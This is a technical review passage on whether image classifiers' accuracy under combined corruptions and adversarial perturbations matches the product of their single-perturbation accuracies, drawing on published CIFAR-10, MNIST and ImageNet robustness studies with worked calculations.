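In the CIFAR-10 results, adding noise before filtering gave 3.1 to 8.4 points higher accuracy under attack than filtering first. A product of single accuracies cannot reflect this difference, because A × B equals B × A.

Ordinary blur and noise show why order matters. Suppose a row of five grey pixels each has a brightness of 100. The blur replaces each pixel with the average of itself and its two neighbours, and the noise adds +12, −6, +9, −15 and +3 to the five pixels in order. The table shows the middle three pixels, which have neighbours on both sides.

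| | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Noise only | 94 | 109 | 85 |
| Noise, then blur | 105 | 96 | 99 |
| Blur, then noise | 94 | 109 | 85 |

When the blur comes second, pixel 2 becomes (112 + 94 + 109)/3 = 105, and the largest error among the three pixels falls from 15 to 5. When the blur comes first, the noise is added after the averaging and stays at full strength.

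More generally, if B is the blur, x the picture and n the noise, adding the noise before blurring gives Bx + Bn, and adding it afterward gives Bx + n. The picture is equally blurred either way, so only the noise differs. Averaging three independent noise values reduces their standard deviation by a factor of √3, to 58% of its original value. A two-dimensional Gaussian blur with a width of s pixels multiplies the standard deviation by about 1/(2s√π), so a width of two pixels reduces it to 14% (calculated for this text). The remaining noise is also smoother, and a network might react differently to it than to unblurred noise of the same strength.

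Blur and noise occur in both orders in practice. A badly focused camera lens blurs the image before the sensor adds noise, while smoothing software blurs it afterwards. If the two orders give different joint accuracies, the product can match at most one of them.

The better order can also vary. Stalder and colleagues expected that applying noise before the filter would help clean accuracy, because the filter would remove some of the noise, but they could not determine from their theory which order would be more robust to attacks. On Imagenet10, filtering first was 1.4 to 2.0 points better under three of the four attacks, a difference within the variation between training runs.

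### A benchmark with both orders

*Benchmarking Robustness of Deep Learning Classifiers Using Two-Factor Perturbation* (Dai and Berleant, 2021) tests pairs of perturbations in both orders. Its benchmark has 69 versions of 500 CIFAR-10 images: one clean, 26 with a single perturbation (with some repeats), and 42 with two. The two-perturbation versions combine salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, with either Gaussian noise or a rotation of 30 or 60 degrees in either direction. These 42 versions come from 21 combinations of type and strength, each applied in both orders.

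These 69 sets could be used to test both the product rule and the effect of order, but the published tables give only each network's average, lowest and highest accuracy across them. For networks trained on clean images, accuracy ranged from 83.2% to 92.1% for AlexNet, from 85.5% to 91.5% for ResNet50, and from 86.4% to 94.9% for VGG-19. Reversing the order of any pair therefore changed accuracy by at most 8.9, 6.0 and 8.5 points respectively (calculated for this text), and possibly by much less.

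The tables do separate the two orders for training images with both kinds of noise. Networks trained with salt-and-pepper noise first averaged 89.67% (AlexNet), 81.97% (ResNet50) and 89.77% (VGG-19) over the 69 test sets. With Gaussian noise first, the averages were higher by at most 1.4 points, at 89.75%, 82.17% and 91.18%. In six similar comparisons by Dai and Berleant (2023), the two orders differed by 0.1 to 1.3 points, but salt-and-pepper first was ahead in five. Since the direction mostly reversed, these results suggest that training order had little consistent effect.

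The images themselves can differ much more by order. *Discovering Limitations of Image Quality Assessments with Noised Deep Learning Image Sets* (2022), by the same two researchers, applied the 69 conditions to another sample of CIFAR-10 images and scored them with BRISQUE, an automatic measure of image quality. Reversing the order changed the average score by at most 0.2 for the two types of noise, but by 3.7 to 9.8 for salt-and-pepper noise and rotation. BRISQUE is a poor guide to quality on such small images, and it gave nearly all the images with both types of noise a score of about 43, so the small change for those images is weak evidence that order doesn't matter. The larger change shows that rotating an image before adding noise produces a measurably different picture from rotating it afterward.

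### Which pairs commute

Two perturbations commute if both orders give the same image. Ignoring rounding and the edges of the picture, several common pairs commute exactly:

- two brightness shifts, or a brightness shift and additive noise
- two additive noises, if each has the same random values in both orders
- two ordinary blurs, each of which averages pixels with fixed weights
- an ordinary blur and a brightness shift, or an ordinary blur and a shift by a whole number of pixels.

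Brightness and contrast changes may not commute. If the contrast change halves every pixel value, a pixel at 100 becomes 70 when brightness is first increased by 40, and 90 when brightness is increased afterwards. If the contrast change instead moves every pixel towards the image's average brightness, the order makes no difference, because the brightness increase raises the average by the same amount. Noise and contrast changes don't commute in either case, since reducing the contrast after adding noise also reduces the noise.

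Some pairs of perturbations commute only on average. Rotating an image by 90 degrees moves any noise already in it, so adding noise before the rotation gives a different image from adding the same noise afterward. But if the noise is independent and equally strong at every pixel, both orders produce the same distribution of images, so the network's expected accuracy is the same.

Salt-and-pepper and Gaussian noise nearly commute when the salt-and-pepper noise affects few pixels. If it affects 10% of them, the other 90% are the same in either order, given the same random values. The affected pixels are exactly black or white if the salt-and-pepper noise is applied second, but some of them can turn grey if the Gaussian noise is applied second.

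Clipping, which limits pixel values to the range 0 to 255, can stop two perturbations from commuting. Suppose two neighbouring pixels have values of 250 and 50, and the perturbations are a brightness increase of 30 and a blur that averages the two pixels. Blurring first gives 150, and brightening then gives 180. Brightening first gives 255 and 80, because 280 is clipped to 255, and blurring then gives 167.5. Clipping can also stop perturbations from cancelling. Brightening a pixel at 250 by 30 and then darkening it by 30 leaves it at 225, while the opposite order returns it to 250.

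Resampling has a similar effect. After a 30-degree rotation, most of the new pixels fall between old ones, so software usually calculates them as weighted averages of their neighbours. A pixel in the middle of four old ones gets their average, which halves the standard deviation of any independent noise already present. Noise added after the rotation keeps its full strength and also covers the blank corners that the rotation creates. Cropping and resizing average pixels in much the same way, so they don't commute with noise either.

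## Adversaries that choose both perturbations

An adversary tries many versions of each image and keeps one that makes the model err, whereas a camera's blur and noise don't depend on the model's weaknesses. The adversary's selection changes what single and joint accuracy mean, and it usually makes the product rule overestimate joint accuracy. The products and additive predictions below were calculated for this report from published accuracies and don't appear in the papers.

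### Why a search differs from a random draw

Suppose an adversary may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels. An image survives this joint attack only if the model labels it correctly for every permitted combination of angle and shift. Those combinations include every angle with no shift and every shift with no rotation, so an image that survives the joint attack must also survive the rotation-only and shift-only attacks. True joint accuracy therefore can't exceed union accuracy.

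Two earlier complications disappear when the adversary chooses both perturbations. The adversary can leave an image unchanged, so any image that the model mislabels when clean counts as an error under every attack. Lucky corrections are then impossible, and A/c is the exact share of initially correct images that the model still labels correctly under attack. Perturbations also can't cancel to the model's benefit, because the adversary can avoid the pairs that cancel. The interaction term is therefore zero or negative, so joint accuracy can exceed the normalised product only if there is positive dependence.

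The number of options also multiplies, so an adversary that can try 25 shifts and 31 angles has 775 combinations to choose from. As an extreme example, suppose each transformation independently has a 1% chance of fooling the model. The model would classify about 78% of images correctly under all 25 shifts and 73% under all 31 angles. The product is 57%, but the model would classify only 0.04% of images correctly under all 775 combinations. The effect is much weaker in real models, because a model that is right at 10 degrees is usually right at 12, but it still pushes joint accuracy below the product.

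### Union, affine and full-composition adversaries

Tramèr and Boneh define the first two of the following adversaries in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022) study the third in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations*.

- The union adversary picks one of two attacks for each image and can use that attack's full budget. Accuracy against it is the union accuracy.
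- The affine adversary splits its effort between the attacks. For example, it may use half the permitted noise with half the permitted rotation, or a quarter of one with three quarters of the other.
- The full-composition adversary can use both budgets in full.

Each adversary can do everything the previous one can, so accuracy never rises from one to the next. The product rule is a prediction for full composition, because the single-perturbation accuracies it multiplies come from attacks with full budgets. Rowe and colleagues argue that splitting the budget "unreasonably constrains" the attacker, since people can't tell a rotated image from the same rotated image with faint noise added.

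Tramèr and Boneh's Claim 3 concerns linear classifiers, which multiply each pixel by a fixed weight, add up the results and choose between two labels according to whether the total is above zero. It covers pairs of attacks that both add noise to the pixels but measure its size differently. For these pairs, an affine adversary, which can split its noise budget between the two attacks, is no stronger than a union adversary, which must choose one. Suppose the first attack can lower the score for the right answer by at most 4, and the second by at most 6. Half of each lowers it by at most 2 + 3 = 5. Every split gives a weighted average of 4 and 6, so the adversary does best by using only the second attack.

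This is dose addition again, with the score as the margin. A full-composition adversary could lower the score by 10, so an image with a score of 8 would still be classified correctly under the other two adversaries but not under this one.

Claim 3 also holds for networks that behave linearly around each image, but it can fail for others. Tramèr and Boneh construct a two-class task with one strong cue and many weak ones. A non-linear classifier gets at least 65% right against the union adversary, but no classifier can do better than guessing (50%) against the affine adversary. The affine adversary uses a third of one budget to erase the strong cue and two thirds of the other to cancel the weak ones. The union adversary can use only one attack per image, so it can't remove both kinds of cue.

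Their Theorem 4 shows that when one of the attacks is spatial, an affine adversary can be stronger than the union adversary even against a linear classifier. In the simplified setting described earlier, a rotation or shift swaps the strong feature with a feature in one of N positions. The proof constructs an input that survives either attack but not a mixture:

1. Let E be the most that pixel noise can lower the score. Choose an input with a score of 1.1E, so that noise alone leaves 0.1E and the answer stays right.
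2. Arrange the features so that the worst possible swap also costs exactly E. The answer again stays right.
3. Arrange for that swap to need only 2/N of the spatial budget. The rest of the budget can do no further damage.
4. Let the affine adversary make the swap and put the remaining 1 − 2/N of its effort into noise. The total damage is E + (1 − 2/N)E, which is 1.96E for N = 49, so the answer becomes wrong.

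Claim 3 doesn't apply here because reducing a spatial budget doesn't necessarily reduce the damage proportionally. The theorem proves that mixing helps the adversary, but not by how much.

Tramèr and Boneh measured the difference on 1,000 test images, using networks trained on the worse of the two attacks for each image. Letting the adversary mix pixel noise with rotations and shifts lowered accuracy from 83.8% (union) to 62.6% (affine) on MNIST, and from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10. Mixing two kinds of pixel noise on CIFAR-10 lowered accuracy only from 61.1% to 58.0%, which is roughly consistent with Claim 3.

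For the MNIST network, clean accuracy was 98.9% and accuracy under each perturbation alone was 89.6% and 85.6%, so the normalised product is 77.6%. Union accuracy was six points above this product, which indicates positive dependence. Affine accuracy was 15 points below it, even though the affine adversary had to split its budget.

Rowe and colleagues prove a more negative result for full composition. In almost the same setting, no linear classifier can do better than guessing, although one can be over 99% accurate on clean inputs. The pixel noise is strong enough that each weak feature, on average, indicates the wrong answer. The spatial attack can move the strong feature to an eighth of all positions.

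In a rough version of the argument, worked out for this text, the classifier has to rely on the strong feature after the noise is added. The adversary can move that feature to the reachable position with the lowest weight, so every reachable position needs a high weight. But the misleading weak features in those positions then also get high weights, and together they outweigh the strong one. With 800 features and 100 reachable positions of weight 1, the strong feature adds about 0.93 to the score, while the 99 weak features in the other reachable positions subtract a total of about 3.5. Rowe and colleagues note that sufficiently deep networks may escape this limit.

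### Rotations and shifts on ordinary classifiers

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) tested rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width or height. They used a small convolutional network for MNIST and ResNets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To find the worst case, they searched a grid of 31 angles and five shifts in each direction. They also measured accuracy when each image received one random rotation, one random shift or both.

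| Network | Random: product | Random: measured | Worst case: product | Worst case: additive rule | Worst case: measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, standard | 95.0% | 94.2% | 64.2% | 61.5% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10, standard | 72.0% | 60.9% | 17.7% | 0% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet, standard | 65.5% | 63.4% | 35.8% | 29.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 72.1% | 73.2% | 49.1% | 46.1% | 52.8% |

The product is much too high for worst-case accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For random transformations, it is within about two points of the measured accuracy on MNIST and ImageNet but 11 points too high on CIFAR-10. In the worst case on MNIST, the additive rule's 61.5% is also the lowest possible union accuracy, which is the share of test digits classified correctly under every rotation alone and every shift alone. At least 35 of every 100 test digits must therefore meet that standard but be misclassified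 under some combination of rotation and shift.

The last row is for a network that Engstrom and colleagues trained on the most damaging of ten random transformations of each image. Its joint accuracy is 3.7 points above the product, so positive dependence, the tendency of the same photographs to withstand both rotation and shifting, must contribute at least that much.

The dataset seems to matter more than the training method. Engstrom and colleagues tested 19 networks in this way. Worst-case joint accuracy was below the product for all 13 networks trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10, but above it for four of the six trained on ImageNet, in one case by only 0.2 points.

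Cropping doesn't explain the difference, which remained in a second test where Engstrom and colleagues put each image on a larger black canvas so that no part of it was lost. Joint accuracy was below the product for all four CIFAR-10 networks and above it for all four ImageNet networks, though by less than a percentage point for two of them. For the standard ImageNet network, the product was 9.1% and measured joint accuracy was 15.4%. ImageNet photographs may vary more in difficulty, which would strengthen the dependence, but this experiment can't confirm that.

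Training on transformed images reduced the gap between the product and measured accuracy on CIFAR-10. For the network trained on the worst of ten transformations from a slightly wider range, the product was 74.3% and measured accuracy was 71.2%. The additive rule gave 73.4%, so much of the improvement may come from the smaller drops in accuracy, which make large errors less likely under any of the rules.

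Engstrom and colleagues also combined rotations and shifts with pixel attacks. From graphs of accuracy against the amount of pixel noise, they concluded that the combination lowered accuracy in an "(approximately) additive manner". The additive and product rules nearly agree when either loss is small, so this description is also compatible with the product rule over part of the range.

### Separating dependence from interaction

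Rowe and colleagues published single, union and joint accuracies for the same networks, so their results can be used to test the product rule's two assumptions separately. They used TRADES, which trains a network to label clean images correctly and to give similar outputs on clean and attacked images. The setting β controls the weight of the second goal. The table shows three CIFAR-10 networks trained with β = 6 but with different attacked images. "Spatial" means a rotation and a shift.

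| Training images | Clean | Pixel attack | Spatial attack | Product | Union | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks only | 84.9% | 53.0% | 18.5% | 11.6% | 10.6% | 3.5% |
| The worse of pixel and spatial | 84.7% | 50.7% | 77.4% | 46.3% | 49.9% | 14.3% |
| Pixel, spatial and both together ("TRADES-All") | 83.7% | 49.5% | 76.0% | 44.9% | 49.2% | 35.3% |

For the network trained only on pixel attacks, the dependence term (union minus product) is about −1 point and the interaction term (joint minus union) is −7 points. Independence is a good approximation when the attacks are applied separately, but most of the images that survive each attack alone fail when the attacks are combined. Joint accuracy is less than a third of the product.

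For TRADES-All, the dependence term is +4.2 points and the interaction term is −13.8. Union accuracy is only 0.3 points below pixel accuracy, so the model correctly classifies nearly every image under the spatial attack that it correctly classifies under the pixel attack. This strong dependence offsets nearly a third of the damage from interaction, so the product is too high by 9.6 points rather than 13.8.

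The network trained on the worse of the two attacks has terms of +3.6 and −35.6 points. Its single accuracies are within 1.4 points of TRADES-All's, and its union accuracy is within one point, but its joint accuracy is 21 points lower. So no formula based on clean, single and union accuracies could predict both networks' joint accuracies well. The additive rule does no better here, predicting 43.3% for this network and 41.8% for TRADES-All.

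TRADES-All also trained on images with both perturbations, which is an important difference between the two networks. But training on combined images alone wasn't enough. A fourth network, trained only on those, had a joint accuracy of 19.4%, compared with a product of 32.7%. Rowe and colleagues suggest that alternating between kinds of attack helps.

Dependence can matter even more with a longer list of attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) gives accuracies for networks under 12 separate attacks, including pixel noise, colour changes, artificial snow and elastic warping. One network trained against pixel noise had a clean accuracy of 84.5% and a union accuracy of 13.2% across all 12 attacks, about 11 times the normalised product of 1.2%. This fits Tramèr and Boneh's observation that, for most images, their networks resisted either every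 attack or none, though neither result measures interaction.

### Measured accuracies are upper bounds

Like measured margins, measured accuracy under attack can overestimate the true value but not underestimate it, because the search may miss perturbations that cause errors. A search over both perturbations has more settings to explore than a search over one, so it may miss more errors. A weak search can therefore hide synergy or make it look like antagonism.

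Engstrom and colleagues compared three ways to search for the worst rotation and shift on the standard CIFAR-10 network. Gradient search, which repeatedly adjusts both in the direction that increases the network's error, left 62.7% of images correctly classified. Taking the worst of ten random tries left 20.1%, and searching the full grid left 2.8%. The gradient search failed to find the worst case, since adding shifts cannot raise worst-case accuracy above the 24.7% measured under rotation alone. Using only its result would put joint accuracy far above the product of 17.7%. On one ImageNet network, gradient search even left slightly more images correct than no attack (66.05% against 65.96%).

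A stronger pixel attack also made a large difference on MNIST. When Rowe and colleagues replaced projected gradient descent with a more adaptive method, TRADES-All's accuracy under the pixel attack fell by only 3.1 points, from 95.3% to 92.2%, but its joint accuracy fell by 13.6 points, from 75.4% to 61.7%. The gap between the product and the joint accuracy therefore grew from 15 to 26 points, although the network was the same.

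Even the stronger figures may be too high. Rowe and colleagues' joint attack first finds the worst rotation and shift, then adds noise. It would miss any angle that looks harmless on its own but does more damage once noise is added. Their measured union accuracies are also imperfect. One is 2.13% for an undefended MNIST network, although accuracy under the spatial attack alone is only 0.19%.

### Colour changes and longer combinations

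*Generalizing Adversarial Training to Composite Semantic Perturbations* (Tsai, Hsiung and colleagues, 2021) combined six attacks on CIFAR-10 images: changes in hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotations of up to ten degrees, and pixel noise. The combined attack adjusts one component at a time by following the gradient. It can also search for the most damaging order by gradually giving more weight to the positions where each component increases the network's error.

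The product rule works well for pairs that combine pixel noise with one other attack. Across six defended networks and five pairs each, its predictions are off by 1.2 points on average, and measured accuracy is below the prediction in 27 of the 30 cases. But most of the colour and rotation attacks did little damage alone, so the additive rule gives similar predictions. For example, one network had 87.0% clean accuracy, 81.2% under rotation and 73.7% under pixel noise. For the two attacks combined, the product rule gives 68.8% and the additive rule gives 67.9%, while the measured accuracy was 67.6%.

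The product does much worse for longer combinations. The table compares that network, which was trained on pixel attacks, with one trained on composite images, a method Tsai and colleagues call generalised adversarial training.

| Training | Attacks combined | Product | Measured, random order | Measured, searched order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel attacks | All except pixel noise | 59.8% | 44.4% | 25.1% |
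| Pixel attacks | All six | 50.7% | 26.0% | 16.1% |
| Generalised | All except pixel noise | 75.7% | 72.7% | 64.0% |
| Generalised | All six | 61.1% | 53.2% | 45.5% |

The predictions were good for pairs of attacks but not for five or six, especially for the network that hadn't been trained on combinations. The attack that searched for an order also had the advantage of being able to repeat its whole search up to five times.

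*Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness* (Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues, 2022), a later version of the work, used twice as many search steps for each component. It reports the same clean accuracy for the pixel-trained network and used the same limits on all six attacks, but measured joint accuracy fell from 16.1% to 3.7%. An attack that adjusted all the components at once fooled the network on 72% of the images it had first labelled correctly, compared with about 96% (calculated from the accuracies) for the attack that adjusted them one at a time. Hsiung and colleagues attribute the difference to the larger number of variables in the simultaneous search.

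The order of the perturbations, which an adversary can choose, also affected attack success on ImageNet. Against a pixel-trained network, changing the hue before adding pixel noise succeeded on 72.3% of the images the network had initially classified correctly, compared with 64.6% for the reverse order. When the attack changed contrast instead of hue, the success rates were 58.2% and 48.8%. Noise added last can be fitted to the final image, whereas a later colour change may disturb noise added earlier.

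Generalised adversarial training helped most against the colour and rotation attacks. On ImageNet, a standard network's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 50.9% under a hue attack, 21.1% under all five attacks other than pixel noise, and zero under all six. The network trained on composite images started lower, at 60.0%, but scored 51.0%, 38.9% and 11.8% under the same attacks. Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading pixel-robust CIFAR-10 networks by their accuracy under a standard pixel attack and under the composite attacks. The rank correlations were only 0.36 and 0.38, so a network's robustness to pixel noise poorly predicted its robustness to combinations.

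### Where the product comes close

The product rule fits the results better in *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples* (Jordan, Manoj and colleagues, 2019). They combined pixel noise on CIFAR-10 with either a small rotation and shift or a smooth warp that moves each pixel by up to 1.6 pixels.

| Training attacks | Attack added to pixel noise | Product | Additive rule | Measured |
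|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Rotation and shift | 27.6% | 15.8% | 18.7% |
| Pixel noise with rotation and shift | Rotation and shift | 28.9% | 21.0% | 28.2% |
| Pixel noise | Warp | 6.6% | 0% | 5.4% |
| Pixel noise with warp | Warp | 10.9% | 0% | 9.7% |

The product is within about one point of the measured accuracy in three of the four cases. In the first case, the additive rule is closer, and training on the combination nearly removed the product's error. The measured accuracies may be too high because Jordan and colleagues searched for rotations and shifts by following the gradient, which Engstrom and colleagues found unreliable. In one case, measured accuracy rose from 0.49% under pixel noise alone to 0.69% when the adversary could also rotate and shift the image.

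Jordan and colleagues also varied the permitted amounts of noise and warping for the network in the last row. On a plot of the two amounts, the lines of equal accuracy were nearly straight, as expected under dose addition. The network classified 28.2% of images correctly with half the noise and half the warp, compared with 24.3% with the full warp alone and 36.1% with the full noise alone.

Dose addition and the product rule can both hold if margins are exponentially distributed. In that case, the half-and-half mixture should leave 29.6% correct, which is close to the measured figure. This is only a rough check on one network, but it is a rare case where the measurements fit both.

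They also prove that combining noise and warping can produce images that neither attack can produce alone. In a flat patch of sky, moving pixels changes almost nothing, but noise can still change each pixel by its full limit. At a sharp edge, a small movement can replace a dark pixel with a much lighter one, exceeding the noise limit. An image with both kinds of region can therefore be changed in ways that require both attacks. The proof doesn't show that these images fool a classifier more often, but it helps explain how harmful interaction can arise.

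### More recent tests

Nan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *NAPPure*, tested four attacks together on photographs of traffic signs: blur, a covering patch, geometric distortion and pixel noise. NAPPure estimates the clean image and the perturbation's settings at the same time. With a version designed for mixed perturbations, the classifier was 54.5% accurate under all four attacks, compared with 12.7% with no defense.

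These figures are not a valid test of the product rule, because Nan and colleagues weakened each attack in the combined test to keep the signs recognisable. The defended system's combined accuracy was 54.5%, whereas multiplying its accuracies under each full-strength attack alone gives about 13%. This gap mainly reflects the weaker attacks rather than antagonism, since 54.5% is higher even than the system's 37.4% accuracy under full-strength distortion alone.

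The usable comparisons of single and joint attacks in this section date from 2017 to 2022 and mostly test ResNets and other convolutional networks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) covers 21 attacks, but it studies how training against one affects robustness to another and doesn't measure accuracy under joint attacks. In its experiments, training against pixel noise made a network more robust to most colour, weather and similar attacks, but training against most of those attacks made it less robust to pixel noise.

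*Robust Validation to Geometric Perturbations for Autonomous Pose Estimation* (2026) searches for the worst rotation and contrast change together. The system it tests estimates an object's position and orientation instead of choosing a label. Under the most extreme limits, the search drove the survival rate to nearly zero. This is weak evidence for or against multiplication, because the product of the separate survival rates is also near zero whenever either attack alone almost always succeeds.

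## Measured accuracy under joint natural corruptions

Natural corruptions aren't chosen to fool a particular model, so joint accuracy could be higher or lower than multiplying their separate effects would predict. Testing this requires clean accuracy, accuracy under each corruption alone, and accuracy under both together, all for the same model and images. Most of the larger studies omit at least one of these figures; the two-factor benchmark, for example, reports only averages. The products below are this report's calculations, and several rely on averaged or borrowed figures.

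### Six corruptions in 160 combinations

In *Modularity Trumps Invariance for Compositional Robustness*, Mason, Sasaki and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers on single corruptions and tested them on combinations. They used six corruptions, each at one fixed severity: a contrast change, Gaussian blur, impulse noise (which overwrites random pixels), inverted colours, a 90-degree rotation and a swirl. The training data contained a clean copy of each image and six copies, each with a different corruption.

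Six corruptions can form 1,950 combinations of two or more if different orders are counted separately. Mason and colleagues tested 160 of these combinations on each of three datasets: EMNIST (handwritten characters in 47 classes), CIFAR-10, and FaceScrub (photographs of 388 people).

The table compares the results of two ways of training an ordinary network. Empirical risk minimisation, the standard method, minimises the average error over the training images. Contrastive training also rewards the network for forming similar internal representations of differently corrupted copies of an image. The ceiling is the accuracy of a model trained and tested on clean images.

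| Corruptions per image | Possible ordered combinations | Tested | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | Near the ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | 30 | Far above chance, but always below the ceiling |
| 3 | 120 | 40 | Relatively good |
| 4 | 360 | 30 | Lower again |
| 5 or 6 | 1,440 | 60 | Rarely above chance |

Accuracies for individual combinations appear only in heat maps, but round numbers are enough to show that the product rule fails here. Suppose a CIFAR-10 model has 90% clean accuracy and 85% accuracy under each corruption alone. The normalised product for all six corruptions is then 64%, well above the 10% expected by chance. For the product to fall to 10%, each corruption alone would have to reduce accuracy to about 62%, far below the clean accuracy of 90%.

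Dependence can't explain the gap either. If images that the model mislabels when clean stay mislabelled, the six corruptions applied separately can cause new errors on at most 6 × 5 = 30 of every 100 images, so union accuracy is at least 60%. With joint accuracy at 10%, the model would label at least half of all the images correctly under every corruption alone but mislabel those same images under all six together.

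Some of this interaction must come from lost information, since a blurred, noisy, low-contrast picture is hard for anyone to recognise. But inverting the colours or rotating the image by 90 degrees loses no information, because a computer can undo either exactly. Mason and colleagues point out that neither training method reached the ceiling on any pair, even pairs made only of reversible corruptions. In those cases, the network failed to use information that was still in the image.

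In one of their worked examples, they recorded the average response of a single unit in a CIFAR-10 network to its preferred class, scaled so that the largest response was 1. The response was 1.000 for clean images and fell only slightly under the contrast change alone (0.998) or blur alone (0.955), but it fell to 0.638 under both.

On EMNIST, the consistency of units' responses across single corruptions had no meaningful correlation with the network's accuracy on combinations. Accuracy correlated strongly with how closely a unit's response to a combination matched its response to one of the corruptions in it, but measuring that requires the combined images.

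These networks were trained on every corruption used in the single tests but on none of the combinations. This training probably raised single accuracy much more than joint accuracy, so the product's error may be smaller for a network trained on none of these corruptions, single or combined.

### Undoing each corruption separately

Mason and colleagues also built a modular network, which tests whether the effects of different corruptions can be separated. They constructed it as follows:

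1. Train a network on clean images only, then freeze its weights.
2. For each corruption, insert a small extra module between two layers. Train the module to turn the internal representation of a corrupted image into that of the clean original.
3. Choose the module's position by trying every gap between layers for five rounds of training and keeping the one with the best accuracy on that corruption.
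4. For an image with several corruptions, switch on all the corresponding modules, with those in earlier layers acting first.

A module trained on blur has only received blurred images. If an image is both blurred and inverted, the blur module must remove the blur and leave the inversion in a form the inversion module can handle. If it does this perfectly, the effects are separable, and the network recovers its clean accuracy on the combination.

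The modular network had higher average accuracy on combined corruptions than both ordinary networks in every comparison except pairs on FaceScrub, where the contrastively trained network was slightly more accurate. But the modular network's accuracy still fell as the number of corruptions increased, so their effects were only partly separable. The comparison favours the modular network, because it relies on someone specifying which corruptions are present.

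Separability in this sense doesn't imply the product rule. Even if each module worked equally well with or without other corruptions, the modules might fail on the same difficult images, and joint accuracy would then exceed the product.

The position of the modules had little effect on accuracy under single corruptions but a large effect on accuracy under combinations of them. The results varied substantially between training runs because the selection procedure picked different positions. As with the networks of Rowe and colleagues, no formula based on accuracies under single corruptions could predict these differences.

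Mason and colleagues also tried removing the corruptions from the image itself, using a chain of separate networks that each corrected one kind of corruption. These chains did relatively poorly on two or three corruptions, largely because the result depended on the order of the corrections. With more corruptions, they often did better than every other method, including the modular network.

*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models* (2025) trained more than 5,000 vision models to study how well they handle new combinations of familiar elements. Models with fully separate processing needed 600% more parameters than the baseline. The paper's alternative, Attribute Invariant Networks, needed only 16% more and improved accuracy by 23.43% over the baselines.

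### Random mixtures on ImageNet

*A Modular System for Enhanced Robustness of Multimedia Understanding Networks* (Barbato, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) introduces ImageNetC-mixed, which applies one to three randomly chosen corruptions to each ImageNet image. The corruptions come from ImageNet-C's 15 and four new colour and lighting changes: darkening, a sunset haze, a night effect and a faulty white balance.

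The five networks tested are all ResNet-50s and differ only in training. V1 and V2 are two standard sets of weights, while HA, PRIME and PixMix come from training on artificially varied images. The results for each network include clean accuracy, accuracy on each ImageNet-C corruption, and one overall accuracy on the mixtures. This overall figure pools mixtures with different numbers and types of corruptions, so it doesn't allow an exact test of whether the effects multiply.

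A rough estimate is possible, because the mixtures are random. If a corruption leaves an average share r of clean accuracy, and the choices are independent, the product rule predicts an average share of r² under two corruptions and r³ under three. Assuming equal numbers of images with one, two and three corruptions, predicted accuracy is

c × (r + r² + r³) / 3.

For V2, c is 80.7% and average accuracy under a single corruption is 48.2%, so r is 0.597 and the prediction is 31.4%.

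This leaves out the four new corruptions, for which there are no single-corruption accuracies. The table therefore gives two predictions. The first assumes that the new corruptions are as harmful as the average ImageNet-C corruption. The second assumes that all 19 corruptions are equally likely and that the new ones are only as harmful as brightness change, the mildest ImageNet-C corruption for all five networks.

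| Training | Clean | Average single | Product, new ones average | Product, new ones mild | Measured on mixtures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | 75.7% | 40.1% | 24.2% | 29.8% | 31.2% |
| V2 | 80.7% | 48.2% | 31.4% | 37.3% | 38.2% |
| PixMix | 77.8% | 49.7% | 33.9% | 39.2% | 41.1% |
| PRIME | 76.9% | 53.0% | 38.2% | 43.0% | 43.4% |
| HA | 75.1% | 57.9% | 45.7% | 49.7% | 47.2% |

Under the first assumption, measured accuracy is above the product for all five networks, by up to seven points. Under the second, it is within three points of the product for all five, and below it for HA. The mixtures may also differ from ImageNet-C in severity. These results fit the product rule reasonably well, but they can't establish whether a small antagonism remains. They rule out anything like the collapse that Mason and colleagues found, although a third of the images may have only one corruption and none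 has more than three.

Barbato and colleagues also tested an image cleaner, SyMPIE, which estimates one filter and one colour correction for the whole picture instead of reversing each corruption in turn. For every network, it raised accuracy more on single corruptions (by 2.0 to 4.0 points) than on mixtures (by 1.5 to 2.8 points).

Much more detailed measurements exist, but not in a published table. In *RDumb*, Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023) built a benchmark in which one ImageNet-C corruption gradually replaces another, so they needed to know how hard each pair of corruptions was. They gave each corruption 21 severities, from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25, and measured a ResNet-50's accuracy on the same 5,000 images under each combination. They used more than 463 million corrupted images in total, which matches all 210 ordered pairs at all 441 combinations of severities.

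Since severity 0 means no corruption, this grid includes the clean, single and joint accuracies needed to test the product rule, all for one network on one set of images, with the corruptions applied in both orders. But Press and colleagues used it only to choose corruptions of equal difficulty, and they show the grid for motion blur and Gaussian noise as an illustration. The accuracies in their results tables can't replace the grid, because Press and colleagues selected the pairs to keep the ResNet-50's accuracy near 34%, 17% or 2%.

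### Brightness with contrast

*Model-Based Robust Deep Learning* (2020) tests combined changes on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and on ImageNet. Its method trains an image generator to imitate each change, such as from dark to bright. To combine two changes, it feeds the output of one generator into the other and trains a classifier on the results. The table compares this method with standard training.

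| Dataset | Combined change | Standard training | With chained generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Brighter, higher contrast | 54.9% | 67.2% |
| ImageNet | Brighter, lower contrast | 13.6% | 49.9% |
| ImageNet | Brighter, snow | 53.3% | 58.3% |
| ImageNet | Brighter, fog | 50.3% | 58.8% |
| ImageNet | Lower contrast, fog | 8.4% | 23.2% |

Chaining helped in all five cases, although neither the generators nor the classifiers had seen real examples of the combined change. This result, like those for modular networks, suggests that components learned separately can be useful together.

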